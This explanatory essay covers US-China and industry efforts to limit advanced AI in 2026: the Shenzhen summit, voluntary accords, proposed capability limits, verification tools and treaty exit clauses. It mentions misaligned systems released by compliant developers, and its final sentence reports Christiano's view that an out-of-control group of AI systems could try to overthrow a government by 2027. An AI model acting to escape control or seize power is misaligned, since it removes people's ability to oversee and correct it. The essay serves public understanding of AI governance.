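No international agreement in force limits how capable AI systems may be. The Bletchley Declaration, which more than 20 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to at a 2023 summit in Britain, acknowledged the risks from misuse and misalignment but set no limits. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force.

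At their Washington summit in September 2026, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed on a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. They also agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Bessent said before their next meeting that he expected the two sides to exchange ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

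That meeting was in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this. The understanding concerns who decides to use force and does not limit the systems that either country trains, so a developer could comply fully and still release a misaligned system.

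Governments have moved further apart on limits to AI. In Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. *Il freno d'emergenza dell'Ia*, an opinion article in the Italian newspaper Il Giornale, says that Trump afterwards became open to common guardrails with China. Three days before the meeting, his Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad.

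Bessent argues that an American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. His argument makes sense if the danger is a rival using AI for cyberattacks, but a lead would not protect against a misaligned system built by the leader. The chip restrictions may also reduce the number of developers able to build the most capable systems, as export controls did for nuclear weapons, while giving China more reason to make its own chips.

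Some developers have asked for stronger rules. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in September that the United States and China agree on a "speed limit" for AI systems that improve themselves, modelled on the SALT arms-control agreements of the 1970s. According to Il Giornale, Trump has refused. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, which could change as confidence in safety grows. Developers would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each agreed level of capability. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September without knowing whether other laboratories were following comparable standards, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage. The superpowers wanted inspections for a similar reason, since neither wished to restrain itself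 while the other cheated.

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that outsiders could verify and audit limits on how companies develop and deploy advanced AI. Many of the tools are unfinished, however. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest chips with built-in computing limits and a worldwide register of chip owners, but acknowledge that the hardware changes in particular are not ready.

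Proposals for an agreement also have to say how it would end. Finke recommends limiting computing power for five years while a new organisation works out when it would be safe to raise the limit. If members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or end it. A member could leave earlier on four months' notice if extraordinary events required it. Finke chose four months because that is roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a leading data centre, so members would have time to respond if an outsider started one. The paper wrongly gives the NPT's notice period as six months. It is three, so the proposal would give other members a month more warning than the NPT does, though a departing member could use the four months to prepare a training run.

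The public may be more willing to accept limits than Trump is. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) reported in October on an American poll in which 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat in Congress, has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Neither the poll nor her proposal shows that Americans would accept a limit if they thought China was ignoring it.

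The new alert channel has a hopeful precedent in the direct line that Washington and Moscow set up in June 1963, months after the Cuban missile crisis. They signed the partial test ban that August and the NPT in 1968, and the IAEA's template for inspections followed in 1972. If the United States and China took as long after opening their channel, they would sign an AI treaty in 2031 and have inspection rules in 2035. Christiano thinks an out-of-control group of AI systems could attempt to overthrow a government as early as 2027.
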